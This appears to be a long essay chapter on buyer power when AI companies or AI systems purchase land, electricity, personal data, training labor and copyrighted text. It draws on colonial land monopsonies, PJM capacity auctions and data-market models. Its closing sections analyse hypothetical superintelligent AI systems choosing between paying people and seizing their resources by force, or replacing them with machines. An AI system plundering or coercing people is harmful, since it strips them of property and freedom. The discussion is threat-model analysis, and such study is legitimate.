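In the town with one employer, buyer power eliminated $2,000 an hour in possible gains because 200 people went unhired. Suppose the town is surrounded by 1,000 acres of farmland, and each acre is worth $6,000 to its owner as a farm and $50,000 to an AI buyer. Rival buyers would bid the price up to $50,000 an acre. A single buyer could get all 1,000 acres by paying just over $6,000 an acre. The buyer would keep nearly $44 million that would otherwise have gone to the owners, but the land would end up in the same use either way.

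This result requires owners to have similar minimum prices. The amount of land for sale can vary even though the total is fixed. If some owners are attached to their farms, a buyer that posts one price won't offer enough to buy them out, just as the employer didn't offer enough to hire its most reluctant workers. Supply comes closest to being fixed when one buyer controls every use of the land, because owners can't sell to anyone else and a low price doesn't reduce the amount of land.

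### Selling once

An owner who sells land can replace the rent with interest on the sale price. If an acre rents for $300 a year and savings earn 5%, a price of $6,000 replaces the rent exactly. But if demand from AI later raises the rent to $3,000, the buyer gets the whole increase, whereas a worker whose time becomes more valuable can ask for a raise.

A single buyer of land may be unable to keep its price low if owners expect it to raise its offer later. Suppose half the owners would accept $6,000 an acre and the rest would accept $20,000. The buyer offers $6,000 and gets the first half. It then has reason to offer $20,000 for the rest, since every acre is worth $50,000 to it. Owners who expect the higher offer refuse the first one, so the buyer ends up paying everyone $20,000. The economist Ronald Coase made the equivalent argument in 1972 about a single seller of land. Owners benefit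 only if they can afford to wait and the buyer can't convincingly promise never to raise its offer.

Selling land can also weaken the seller's position in the next bargain. The migrant miner with a family farm could turn down any wage below $3 a day. Once the family has sold the farm and spent the money, he may have to accept almost any wage.

### The only legal buyer in New Zealand

In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Britain and gave the Crown an exclusive right to buy any land that Māori wanted to sell. This right, called pre-emption, lasted until 1865 with one interruption. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner 2000) reports that by 1844 the colonial government had paid just over £4,000 for land and taken in over £40,000 from land sales. Between 1846 and 1853 the government bought 32.6 million acres, nearly half the country, for an average of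 less than a halfpenny an acre.

In Hawke's Bay, on the North Island, the Crown paid about 6 pence an acre between 1851 and 1862. After private buyers entered the market in 1865, they paid more than 13 shillings an acre, or 27 times as much. But they bought later and took only a tenth as much land, possibly the best land. A fairer comparison comes from 1871 to 1884, when the Crown and private buyers were both buying, but the Crown could shut rivals out of any block it wanted. It paid 53% of the private price. That gap probably understates the effect of its buyer power, because the Crown was also lowering private prices by selling cheap land it had acquired earlier.

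Land had been just as cheap before pre-emption. In 1839 the New Zealand Company, a private colonizing firm, claimed to have bought about 20 million acres for goods worth £45,000, and it soon sold land to settlers at £1 an acre. Māori sellers could not know how far prices would rise. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, a naturalist who saw some of the 1839 purchases noted that many sellers thought they were only giving the buyer permission to use the land.

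Banner argues that competition makes up for this kind of ignorance, since sellers don't have to know what their land is worth if several bidders do. The purchases of 1839 are weak evidence against this argument because so few were valid. A government commission received claims to 9.3 million acres and upheld only 468,000.

Officials defended pre-emption as a way to protect Māori from swindlers. The government could have policed fraud and still let private buyers compete, but it would have lost the profit on resale. In 1844 Governor Robert FitzRoy let settlers buy directly, first for a fee of 10 shillings an acre, which deterred nearly everyone, and then for a penny an acre, which led to many sales. The British government recalled FitzRoy, and an 1846 law made private purchases a crime.

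A single buyer can also buy too little. In the early 1840s the government had hardly any money for land, so Māori who wanted to sell often couldn't sell to anyone.

By the mid-1850s, many North Island tribes had agreed to stop selling land. Pre-emption made the agreement easier to keep. The only buyer refused to pay more when land became scarce, so tribes had less temptation than usual to break it.

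The colony ended pre-emption in 1865 and set up a court to give individual Māori legal title to tribal land. If 500 people owned a block, each share carried the right to use all of it. One owner could lease a share to a settler, who could then graze cattle on the entire block. The other 499 had to sell or let the settler use their land without paying them. So much land came up for sale that prices had fallen sharply by the early 1870s. Māori now had more than one possible buyer, but they had lost the power to refuse as a group. By the end of the century, about 11 million acres had passed permanently from Māori to British owners through the court.

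The government partly restored its monopsony in the 1870s and found a way to get land from owners who would not sell. It guaranteed their credit with local shopkeepers, took over the debts, and foreclosed on land that nobody else could legally buy.

Māori owned more than 60 million acres in 1800 and had 7 million left by 1911. Settlers' governments confiscated a few million of the lost acres and bought nearly all the others. Between 1890 and 1920 they bought 4.2 million acres for about £3.5 million. Māori gave up any later income from that land for a sum that, shared equally, would have given each of them £3 a year for those 30 years, according to Thomson's review of Richard Boast's history, *Buying the Land, Selling the Land*.

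### *Johnson v. M'Intosh*

The United States had a similar rule, under which only the federal government could acquire land from Native American tribes. In 1773 and 1775, land companies bought large tracts from the Illinois and Piankashaw tribes. The tribes later sold the same land to the federal government, which resold some of it to William McIntosh. In 1823 the Supreme Court affirmed this rule and upheld McIntosh's title.

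Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that the rule kept Americans from bidding against each other. The government usually paid less than 2 cents an acre for land east of the Mississippi and charged settlers at least $2. Administrative costs accounted for little of the difference. In Indiana, the government spent about $90,000 on surveys, salaries and land commissions up to 1812, roughly what one land office there took in during its first five months.

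Kades uses an example with two buyers and two one-acre tracts to show why buyers are tempted to compete. Land costs 2 cents an acre if neither buyer outbids the other and $1 if either does, and settlers will pay $3. If both hold back, each makes $2.98 on one acre. If only one holds back, the other buys both acres and makes $4, so both are likely to compete, and each ends up with $2. The ruling removed this temptation because a settler who bought from a tribe now had no legal title to resell. As a result, this cartel hardly had to watch its members, unlike the employer cartels.

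Governments had pursued this goal long before the ruling. In 1643 several New England colonies formed a confederation that could stop its members from competing for the same land. Benjamin Franklin later argued for national control over dealings with the tribes, partly to prevent rivalry between the colonies. In 1793 a group of Native leaders told American negotiators that they could sell their land to anyone they pleased and that "we have never parted with such a power."

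Another explanation for the rule is that it prevented overlapping claims. Kades replies that the government could have registered deeds or auctioned land on the tribes' behalf and passed on the proceeds. A third explanation is that private purchases provoked wars, since a tribe that felt cheated might attack settlers who had nothing to do with the sale. Kades accepts that this was part of the motive. The Independent Institute, a think tank, points out that the rule protected tribes from fraudulent land companies but denied them competing offers, and that the ruling did not require them to sell.

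Buyer power explains only part of the gap between 2 cents and $2. An acre with a secure title and neighbors nearby was worth more than the same acre before settlement. Threats of war also lowered prices. A tribe with sole rights to its land was a single seller, which should have given it some bargaining power. Kades compares this to a ship rescuing another that carries $1 million in gold. If the rescue costs $10,000, both sides gain at any price between the two figures, and the price depends on how well each bargains.

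American negotiators avoided that kind of bargain by setting sellers against each other. Where several groups shared land, William Henry Harrison, then a territorial governor, would get one to sign, and the others had to follow or risk getting nothing. Each purchase also made the next one cheaper, because settlers moved in, spread disease and thinned the game, which left the remaining land worth less to the people who lived on it.

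The rule clearly kept other bidders away and probably lowered prices a good deal, but the evidence can't separate its effect from that of force and disease.

### Sites for data centers

AI companies have no such legal monopoly, and they sometimes offer many times the farm price. American cropland averaged $5,830 an acre in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture. One farmer near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, turned down about $60,000 an acre from data-center developers, more than $15 million in all. Instead, he sold the development rights for around $2 million to a land trust that keeps the land in farming. His choice suggests that his reservation value had little to do with what the land could earn.

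Few landowners will ever get an offer from a data center developer. A data center needs a great deal of electricity, so a field beside a high-voltage line may be worth ten times as much as a similar field 20 miles away. The national effect on farmland should be small for now, because a thousand sites of 1,000 acres each would cover only about 0.1% of American farmland.

Even $60,000 may be well below what a site is worth to the buyer. Owners have trouble finding out because developers often buy through companies with uninformative names and ask local officials to sign secrecy agreements. In 2018, Google sought tax breaks for a data center in Midlothian, Texas, under the name Sharka LLC.

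Developers have a reasonable defense for buying land in secret. Suppose a developer needs four neighboring farms of 100 acres each, and the complete site is worth $20 million. It buys three for $600,000 each. If the fourth owner learns of the plan, she can ask for nearly $20 million, because the other three farms are of little use to the developer without hers. Such demands could stop projects that would benefit everyone involved. But secrecy also keeps the first three owners from asking for a fair share. It would harm them less if several developers wanted the same site, since rival bids would reveal much of its value.

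### Electricity in PJM

PJM runs the largest electricity market in the United States, serving 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It pays power plants for electricity and for capacity, a promise to be available when needed. PJM normally buys capacity by auction about three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand, and pays every plant in the same area the same price.

A small increase in demand can therefore raise everyone's bill. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity and has exactly 100 plants that would each supply one unit for $30. A data center then needs five more units, which cost $300 each. The price of all 105 units rises to $300. The data center pays $1,500, and the existing customers' bill rises from $3,000 to $30,000 for the same capacity. Nearly all of the extra money goes to the owners of the original plants.

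Something like this has happened in PJM. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, trace the price in successive auctions:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt of capacity per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers. It also reports that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that hadn't been built yet.

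The owners of existing power plants gained, and other customers paid much of the bill. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calls the result a "massive wealth transfer". An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive said the monthly capacity charge for a factory that uses 10 megawatts will probably rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Average household bills in New Jersey rose by 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

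Data centers are only part of the reason that power costs more. Capacity accounted for only about a third of the increase in PJM's wholesale cost per megawatt-hour in 2025. Most of the rest came from the price of electricity itself, which rose mainly because of fuel and related costs. Data centers accounted for 9% of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros 2026) puts more of the blame on PJM, estimating that errors in its grid model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model that exaggerates a shortage makes any new demand more expensive.

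Customers have recovered some of the money through politics. After Pennsylvania's governor challenged the high prices, PJM agreed to a cap. Without it, the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72 instead of $325, according to Techstrong.it. Much like buyer power, the cap stops customers from bidding against each other above a certain price.

When supply can't respond, a price cap mostly shifts money from sellers to buyers, as in the land example. Power Magazine reports that only about 525 of the roughly 138,000 megawatts in the latest auction came from new or upgraded capacity. But people can build power plants, and a low price could lead them to build fewer in the long run. Lahvis and colleagues find that even high prices have brought in little new supply so far. Permits and equipment are hard to get, and investors hesitate to build a plant that will run for decades when each auction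 sets the price for only one year.

The monitor wants data centers to bring their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their bids stop raising everyone else's price. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November the monitor joined consumer advocates in asking PJM to postpone the December auction until the forecast leaves out data centers. A separate auction would protect other customers at the expense of existing plant owners. The protection would be incomplete, because data centers would still compete with everyone else for turbines and fuel.

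Customers whose suppliers own power plants or signed long-term contracts earlier are less exposed to the auction price. PJM (2026) notes that customers do not pay the auction price for this hedged demand, so the $16.4 billion total for the latest auction overstates what they will pay.

### Owners and renters

Households differ in much the same way. Suppose two households each earn $50,000 a year from work. One rents its home and spends $20,000 on housing, food and electricity. The other owns its home, spends $8,000 on food and electricity, and earns $10,000 by renting out a field. Suppose also that a united AI buyer, which buys less to keep its own costs down, would raise all prices that depend on land and energy by 50%, while competing AI buyers would double them.

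| | Renter has left | Owner has left |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI buyers | $30,000 | $52,000 |
| United AI buyer | $20,000 | $53,000 |
| Rival AI buyers | $10,000 | $54,000 |

The owner does slightly better when AI buyers compete, but the renter loses another $10,000. If the owner had sold the field for $200,000 before prices rose and earned 5% on the money, competition would leave that household with $44,000 instead of $54,000. A family that owns only its home is protected from higher rent, but it can't collect the gain in the home's value without moving somewhere cheaper.

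This is a serious problem for the claim that people benefit when AI buyers compete. Competition also raises wages, but the renter comes out ahead only if pay rises by more than $10,000 a year. When an hour of work in the town is worth $24, workers earn $7 an hour more under full competition than under a single buyer. That is $14,000 over 2,000 hours, so the renter gains. When the work is worth $16, competition adds only $3 an hour, or $6,000, and the renter would be better off with the single buyer. With these invented numbers, the renter breaks even when the work is worth $20 an hour. As human work loses value, people who have only their labor to sell have less reason to want AI buyers to compete.

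However, a united buyer would not always be better for renters than rival buyers. If it could make each owner a personalized offer, it would have no reason to limit its purchases to keep prices down, and it might buy as much land as rival buyers would. Renters would then face the same shortage of land for food and housing, while owners would get much less for their land.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discuss this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). If machines multiply and need the same scarce resources as people, their demand can raise the cost of living until people who depend on wages can't afford what they need. Wages might fall at the same time, for the reasons Barnett gives. PJM's forecast suggests the pressure on energy could last for decades, with peak summer demand rising from 156 gigawatts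 in 2026 to 253 in 2046, largely because of data centers, although many of these may never be built.

Korinek and Stiglitz also point to a remedy, which is to tax the income from things in fixed supply, since the tax doesn't reduce the amount available. If the government in the example taxed away the owner's extra $10,000 of rent from the field and gave it to the renter, the renter would have $20,000 left under competition, as much as with the united buyer. The owner would have $44,000, which is $8,000 less than before AI buyers arrived, because food and electricity would still cost twice as much. The same tax on new power plants would be riskier, because investors might build fewer of them.

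## Why is data cheap even when several companies want it?

Competition among buyers may raise the price of personal data much less than it raises the price of land. Buyers bid up the price of a field because only one of them can have it, whereas a person can sell the same data to several companies, which gives those companies less reason to outbid each other. One person's data also reveals things about similar people, so withholding it protects little of their privacy once others have sold. The price can therefore collapse even without a cartel or a dominant buyer.

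### Two sisters and a health app

Economists call the effect of one person's data sale on other people a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a company that buys data to predict things about people who would rather not be predictable.

Suppose the company behind a health app wants to predict the health of two sisters, which is very similar (a correlation of 0.9). Removing all its uncertainty about one sister would be worth $100 to the company, and removing half would be worth $50. Each sister puts the harm from complete exposure at $110 and from half exposure at $55. If one sister sells her health record, it removes only half of the uncertainty about her, because health records are imperfect. It also removes 41% of the uncertainty about the other sister, who has sold nothing.

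A sister who sells alone needs $55. Once she has sold, the company knows 41% about the other sister, and buying the other sister's record would raise that to 63%. The other sister can now protect only those 22 percentage points of privacy, so she will sell for $24. The first sister will also accept $24 if she expects the other to sell. The company can therefore buy both records for $49, which is less than the price of one alone.

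Each sister loses $69 worth of privacy and receives $24. Their combined loss exceeds the company's $77 gain, so the sale does more harm than good. The company would still buy both records if each sister valued her privacy at $280. If they valued it at less than $100, the sale would be worthwhile overall, and the low price would only shift the gain to the company.

The sisters could try to refuse together. At $25 each, this is also a stable outcome, because neither would sell alone for less than $55. But the company could pay one sister $55, then offer the other $24, and still gain $46. Only a binding agreement would prevent this. Sisters who bargained together would ask for at least $138 for both records, which is more than the records are worth to the company.

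The price falls further as more people sell. If the company already had records from a great many people who each resembled one of the sisters as closely as her own sister does, it would know 90% of what there is to know about her. By the model's price formula, she would then sell her own record for about $1. We could infer almost nothing from that price about how much she values privacy.

### A million sellers

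*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) reaches a similar result in a model where the harm comes from a shop using the data to set prices. A data company pays each customer only for what their record adds to everyone else's. If the company removes names, so the shop learns about overall demand but not individuals, each payment shrinks toward zero as the number of customers grows. Total payments never exceed a fixed ceiling, while the company's revenue keeps rising.

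If that ceiling were $10,000, for example, 10,000 customers could get at most $1 each, and 10 million could get at most a tenth of a cent each. The company's revenue would be roughly a thousand times higher in the larger market.

People still get paid for their data when the company sells it with names attached, because other people's records can't fully replace a particular person's. An AI buyer that wanted to personalize its wage offers would need named data. Training a language model is closer to the anonymous case, because a model trained on billions of pages would hardly change if one person's pages were missing. Even a generous buyer therefore has little reason to pay much for them.

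Bergemann and colleagues also show that when the externality is helpful, people may trade too little data. Patients who try a new therapy during the same outbreak could use each other's records to work out how much of their recovery was due to the treatment. In the model, a company can't profit from collecting those records, even when sharing them would benefit everyone.

### Why rival buyers may not help

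Competition can raise the price of data if it separates similar people. If the two sisters joined different apps, and the apps did not share data, each sister would again need $55 for a record worth $50, so neither would sell. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people get more out of a service when more people use it, so splitting users between two apps makes each app less useful. That loss can leave everyone worse off overall than with a single company. In other versions of the model, competition does better than monopoly, but it does not reliably fix the problem.

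Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* finds another reason competition can fail to raise the price of data, which is that people can sell the same data to more than one buyer. Suppose a woman's location history is worth $50 to a retailer, and the retailer's use of it would cost her $10 in higher prices. A single data broker would pay her $10 and resell the history for $50. Two brokers would bid the price up to $50 if she could sell to only one of them, but she can sell to both. They would then hold identical data and undercut each other until the retailer paid nothing. A second broker would foresee this and make no offer, so the first would still pay her only $10.

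Exclusive contracts would make brokers bid against each other again, but a broker would have to check that the seller had not sold the same data elsewhere, perhaps under another name. Competition also helps people more when the final use of their data benefits them, because it stops brokers from charging them a fee to share it.

This argument depends on brokers reselling to the same customers. An AI company that uses data itself may still want it after a rival has bought it. But the rival's offer does not give the seller the bargaining power that a second hospital's offer gives a nurse who must choose between them. The seller loses nothing by accepting both companies' offers, so neither company has to outbid the other, and the seller may receive two low payments instead of one high one.

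Payments for personal data have been small. Ichihashi cites an app called Killi that in 2020 paid $1 a month for a personal profile and $3 a month if the user added shopping and browsing records. Competition between platforms may also help the firms that buy data from them rather than the users who supply it. In one version of the model in *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024), users gain nothing however many platforms compete for their data, while those firms pay less.

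### Should people get paid for their data?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue that people who produce useful data are doing work and should be paid for it. They describe the dominant platforms as "data monopsonists" that benefit when everyone regards data as free. As remedies, they propose competition, regulation and a labor movement for data.

In *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, the legal scholar Posner explains why a platform might refuse to pay users even when paying would get it better data. If it paid for some contributions, users could come to expect payment for all of them, much as hiring one more worker in the town meant raising everyone's wages.

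One objection is that each user would receive little money. Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, and around 3.35 billion people used its apps every day. If it had given those people the entire profit, each would have received less than $19 for the year. Users also get free services in return for their data, and some of Meta's profit comes from its software and brand.

That objection is stronger against the hope that payments for data will replace wages than against the claim that people are underpaid. One person's data may add close to nothing even when everyone's data together is worth billions. An individual who threatens to leave therefore has no leverage, but a group that could withhold its data might have a lot. For this reason, Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, and co-authors propose data unions and data strikes. If the models above are right,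 these are a better remedy than more competition. However, a strike would have to include most people with similar data, because the company could learn about the strikers from similar people who kept selling.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a technical alternative in which a go-between would collect everyone's data and remove whatever the sellers' records reveal about people who refuse to sell. The company would then have to pay each sister $69, the full value of the privacy she gives up, so it would not buy. The scheme works only if everyone trusts the go-between with all of their data.

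### Data made to order

AI companies also pay people to produce new data by labeling images, grading a model's answers or writing difficult questions with worked solutions. Pay for this work varies greatly.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Labeling text in Kenya for OpenAI, 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 |
| General work on Mercor's Nova project, November 2025 | $16 |
| General work for people with strong degrees, Mercor | $50–$60 |
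| Software engineers, October 2026 | up to $120 |
| Condensed matter physicists, October 2026 | $170 |
| Civil rights attorneys, October 2026 | up to $400 |

*Time* magazine reported the Kenyan figures in 2023. The specialist rates come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The $50–$60 rate is from the listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* by Mercor, which recruits people to train other companies' models. In January 2026 Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour on its website, according to Fortune (2026).

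A skill raises pay when few people have it and those people can earn well elsewhere. The listings Fortune saw offered as little as $10 an hour to bilingual experts and as much as $150 to finance experts. Learning a second language takes years, but hundreds of millions of people have done it, and many of them live where wages are low. By contrast, a civil rights attorney can bill clients hundreds of dollars an hour, so an AI company has to offer something similar.

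At both ends of the table, pay seems close to what people could earn in other jobs. The Kenyan labelers earned little more than the local minimum wage. We would expect such pay from a powerful buyer, but also from competing buyers who can choose among far more workers than they need.

To tell these apart, we would need to know what the work was worth. OpenAI paid the labelers' employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for their work, and the labelers took home 11–16% of that. Sama said the rest also covered benefits, supervisors, quality checks and facilities, so the gap is not a markdown in the economist's sense. Still, OpenAI was willing to pay far more for an hour of labeling than the labelers received.

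The variation in pay for similar work is better evidence of buyer power. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares advertised rates for jobs open to people in the United States. In a typical category, the best-paying platform offers 4.35 times as much as the worst. Rates for law, medicine and finance together range from $24 to $300. If workers could easily move to whoever paid most, the lowest-paying platforms would struggle to find anyone. Some of this gap must come from broad categories that put surgeons and bookkeepers together, and the site, which earns referral commissions, records advertised rates, not actual pay. But the low elasticity on Mechanical Turk, where much of the work is similar, also suggests that workers don't reliably go where pay is higher.

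*World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in late 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which employed thousands of people at $21 an hour, and soon offered them similar work on a project called Nova at $16. Business Insider reported that the client was Meta and that rates had fallen at other firms too. Mercor may have been able to cut pay by 24% because its workers had few good alternatives. But the work may also have become less valuable as models learned to do more of it, and nobody has published how many people accepted the lower rate.

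The supply of workers is also growing. The newsletter Breaking Even reports that DoorDash opened AI training work to its 8 million couriers in March 2026. It also says that cheaper workers abroad and automation are squeezing general work, while experts earn $45–$250 an hour. But many of those experts have few good alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs.

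Advertised rates also overstate what people earn. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and waiting for work among American data workers' complaints. Someone who is paid $50 an hour for 20 hours but spends another five waiting unpaid earns $40 an hour.

The pay gap between the attorney and the labeler probably exists mostly because qualified attorneys are scarcer and could earn more elsewhere. Buyer power may explain a good part of the difference in pay between platforms that hire the same kind of person. Even the attorney's rate may not last, because an AI company can reuse a good worked example in every later model without paying for it again, and each example makes the next one a little less useful.

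### Books, news and forums

Publishers and websites have more bargaining power than individuals because they control a lot of material and can sometimes refuse access to it. How much they can charge depends largely on what happens if they refuse.

In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors an optional deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years and the author would get half. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

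The two payments are similar in size but are for different things. The judge in the Anthropic case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and scanned them. Under that ruling, an author gains little by refusing to license a book, because an AI company can buy a copy for perhaps $10 and train on it. Anthropic paid the $3,000 to avoid a trial over piracy, in which damages could in theory have exceeded $70 billion.

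Other courts may disagree. That same week, another federal judge in California ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on books without permission would often be illegal. This uncertainty gives owners some bargaining power. Suppose a publisher thinks it has a 30% chance of winning $10,000 per book in court, at a cost of $1,000. It should refuse any offer below $2,000. If the law clearly favored AI companies, that minimum would disappear, and if it clearly favored publishers, the minimum would rise to $9,000.

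Large news publishers have sued AI companies and made deals with them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, would receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and then licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20–25 million a year. A small news site has much less bargaining power, because an AI company can usually find the same facts elsewhere.

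The money paid for forum posts goes to whoever controls access to them. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Reuters. Reddit can block software that copies its pages, and its users have already given it permission to license what they write. If Reddit had shared the money equally among the 73 million people who then used the site each day, each would have received 82 cents a year. A few months later Reddit also sold access to OpenAI, which was possible because several companies can use the same posts at once, unlike a field.

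## Are human sellers better off with rival AI systems or a united one?

Human sellers would probably do better with rival AI systems if those systems had to pay for what they want. If the systems could also use force, rivalry might give them more reason to conquer the sellers or stop them from leaving. A united system would avoid the fighting that rivalry causes, but it would have little reason to share the savings with the sellers.

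The argument for rivals needs five assumptions:

1. AI systems want things that people own or make.
2. They pay for these things.
3. They bid independently.
4. People can switch from one system to another.
5. Rivalry adds more to what people receive than it costs them.

Land and energy may stay valuable to AI systems for longer than human labor does, so people who own land or energy have more to gain from rivalry between those systems than people who have only their labor to sell.

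Rival AI systems could plausibly bid independently, but that independence is fragile, because language models often settled on uncompetitive prices in experiments. Even independent bids may not help people selling data much, since a person can sell the same record to every bidder.

Even peaceful rivalry has costs, such as the overhunting of beaver, the loss of loans to Rwandan coffee farmers and higher bills for renters.

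Whether AI systems would pay at all depends partly on how much they would lose by taking things by force. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which war is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a deal. Suppose people and an AI system both want resources worth 100. People have a 40% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. People can then expect 30 from a war and the system 50, so both prefer any deal that gives people between 30 and 50.

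If the system's chance of winning were to rise to 90% next year, it would then expect 80 from a war and reject any deal that left people with more than 20. People who foresee this can't rely on today's deal and may prefer to fight now. Goldstein thinks such shifts are likely because AI abilities can grow quickly. The model covers only systems about as powerful as people. A much stronger system would lose almost nothing by fighting, so it would have little reason to bargain.

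### Thompson's model of trade and theft

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) comes closest to formally modeling the choice between rival AI systems and a single one. Its model starts with an AI system that is far more capable than people, puts no value on their welfare and wants zinc that they own. The system can buy the zinc or steal it.

In the base model, people can punish theft through their government, but they do so only if punishment costs them less than leaving the theft unpunished. If a theft would cost them $100, they would spend $60 to punish it but not $150. The system anticipates this, so it buys the zinc when people would punish the theft and steals it otherwise. Even in this favorable case, small thefts may go unpunished, like the Instagram follow that a buyer on RentAHuman never paid for.

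Thompson then makes the system too strong to punish and considers what else might restrain it.

With rivals, several equally strong systems each control an area, and people can move some of their production from one area to another. Suppose the local system can take 100 tons of zinc this year by seizing everything, but people then leave and it gets only 20 tons in each later year. If it takes 60 tons a year, people stay. It will hold back if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. In general, if *S* is what it gets by seizing everything, *s* what it gets each year afterwards, *T* what it gets each year by holding back, and δ the value it puts on next year's zinc relative to this year's, it holds back when

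δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With a single system, people have no rival to turn to. But if it takes everything from them, they have less reason to produce, so its future takings fall in this case too. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that rulers who expect to stay in power have a stake in the prosperity of the people they tax. The condition for holding back is the same as with rival systems. Thompson expects AI systems to meet it easily, because a system that never ages has most of its existence ahead of it.

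In the last case, the system lacks that lasting stake because it has only one chance to deal with people. People who expect theft produce just enough to survive, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose zinc will be worth 50 to the system when it is delivered, and the system could earn 40 now by leaving people alone and using its resources elsewhere. It will pay in advance if it values later gains at least 80% as much as present ones.

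| Case | What people can do | If the system is patient | If it is impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government can punish | Punish theft | It buys, if punishment is worth its cost | Same |
| Rival systems | Move to a rival | It takes part of their output | It takes everything once, then many leave for a rival that takes less |
| Single system, lasting stake | Nothing | It takes part of their output | It takes everything, and people produce less from then on |
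| No lasting stake | Produce only what they need | It pays in advance | It ignores them |

Thompson says that people do worse in each successive case, but the payoffs in the model don't support that ranking. If the system is patient, people lose as much with rivals as with a single system. When the system pays in advance, they receive the full gains from trade, which is the best outcome in the model. Rivals clearly help only when the local system is impatient, because people can then escape after the first theft.

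Rivals would probably also help the subjects of patient systems if the amount a system takes could vary, which Thompson's fixed payoffs don't allow. Suppose people would produce 100 tons if the system took nothing, and one ton less for each percentage point of output it takes. A system without rivals would do best by taking 50%. People would then produce 50 tons and keep 25. If it took 40%, they would produce 60 tons and keep 36, while the amount the system gets would fall only from 25 tons to 24. A rival that took 40% could therefore attract everyone while giving up very little per person, as long as people were free to move.

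Thompson ranks every form of theft above trade for the system, whether it has rivals or is a single lasting system, so even competing systems never pay for anything. The model also assumes that the rival takes less from people who flee to it. A footnote suggests that this might be because the rival wants less zinc, is kinder or is better at stealing. If the rival were just as greedy and didn't need to attract people, they would gain nothing by moving.

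The case with payment in advance has different gaps. It doesn't allow the system to force people to work, or to take back its payment along with the finished zinc, though the system is strong enough to do so. Thompson discusses slavery, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output. But the case with payment in advance depends on people's threat to produce very little, which is much weaker if the system can punish them for carrying it out.

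### Would human output stay worth having?

Thompson's most important assumption is that the system will keep wanting what people produce, and the reason given is comparative advantage. Even a system that makes zinc better than people do might leave the job to them and use its computing power for something harder. As the example of the horses showed, this doesn't guarantee that the work is worth the worker's upkeep. If the system controls all the land and energy, that upkeep includes the value of whatever else it could do with the land and energy that people use.

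A system's patience could then be dangerous to people. Suppose a system takes 60 tons of zinc a year from the people on some land, and machines there would give it 80. Installing the machines would use resources worth 200 tons, once. If the system values next year's zinc at 80% of this year's, the extra 20 tons a year are worth only 80 tons to it now, so it keeps the people. If it values next year's zinc at 95%, they are worth 380 tons, so it replaces the people with machines.

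Thompson warns that short-sighted AI systems would be more likely to plunder. That follows if people are the only source of zinc, but if machines can replace them, a short-sighted system might be safer. If a system needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests they could pay it to limit the harm it does, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) is more pessimistic about trade itself, with a model in which people and weaker AI systems end up buying nothing from much more powerful systems and so get no economic benefit from them. This result depends on how money circulates among the model's buyers and sellers. If it holds more widely, trade would produce few gains that rival bids could shift toward people.

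### When competition for workers leads to force

Rivals that want human labor may also decide to stop people from switching between them. This happened in Russia, where landowners competed fiercely for peasants in the sixteenth century and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. By the middle of the seventeenth century, the peasants were serfs.

Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) explains this by the scarcity of labor. The Russian state needed a large army and paid its soldiers with land, which peasants were supposed to farm for them. But land was plentiful, and conquests along the Volga after 1552 added more. A peasant who could grow 100 bushels on free land wouldn't work for a landowner for much less. Even if landowners owned all the land, they would bid against each other for peasants until they paid close to 100 bushels. If the peasant couldn't leave and needed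 50 bushels to live, the landowner could keep the other 50.

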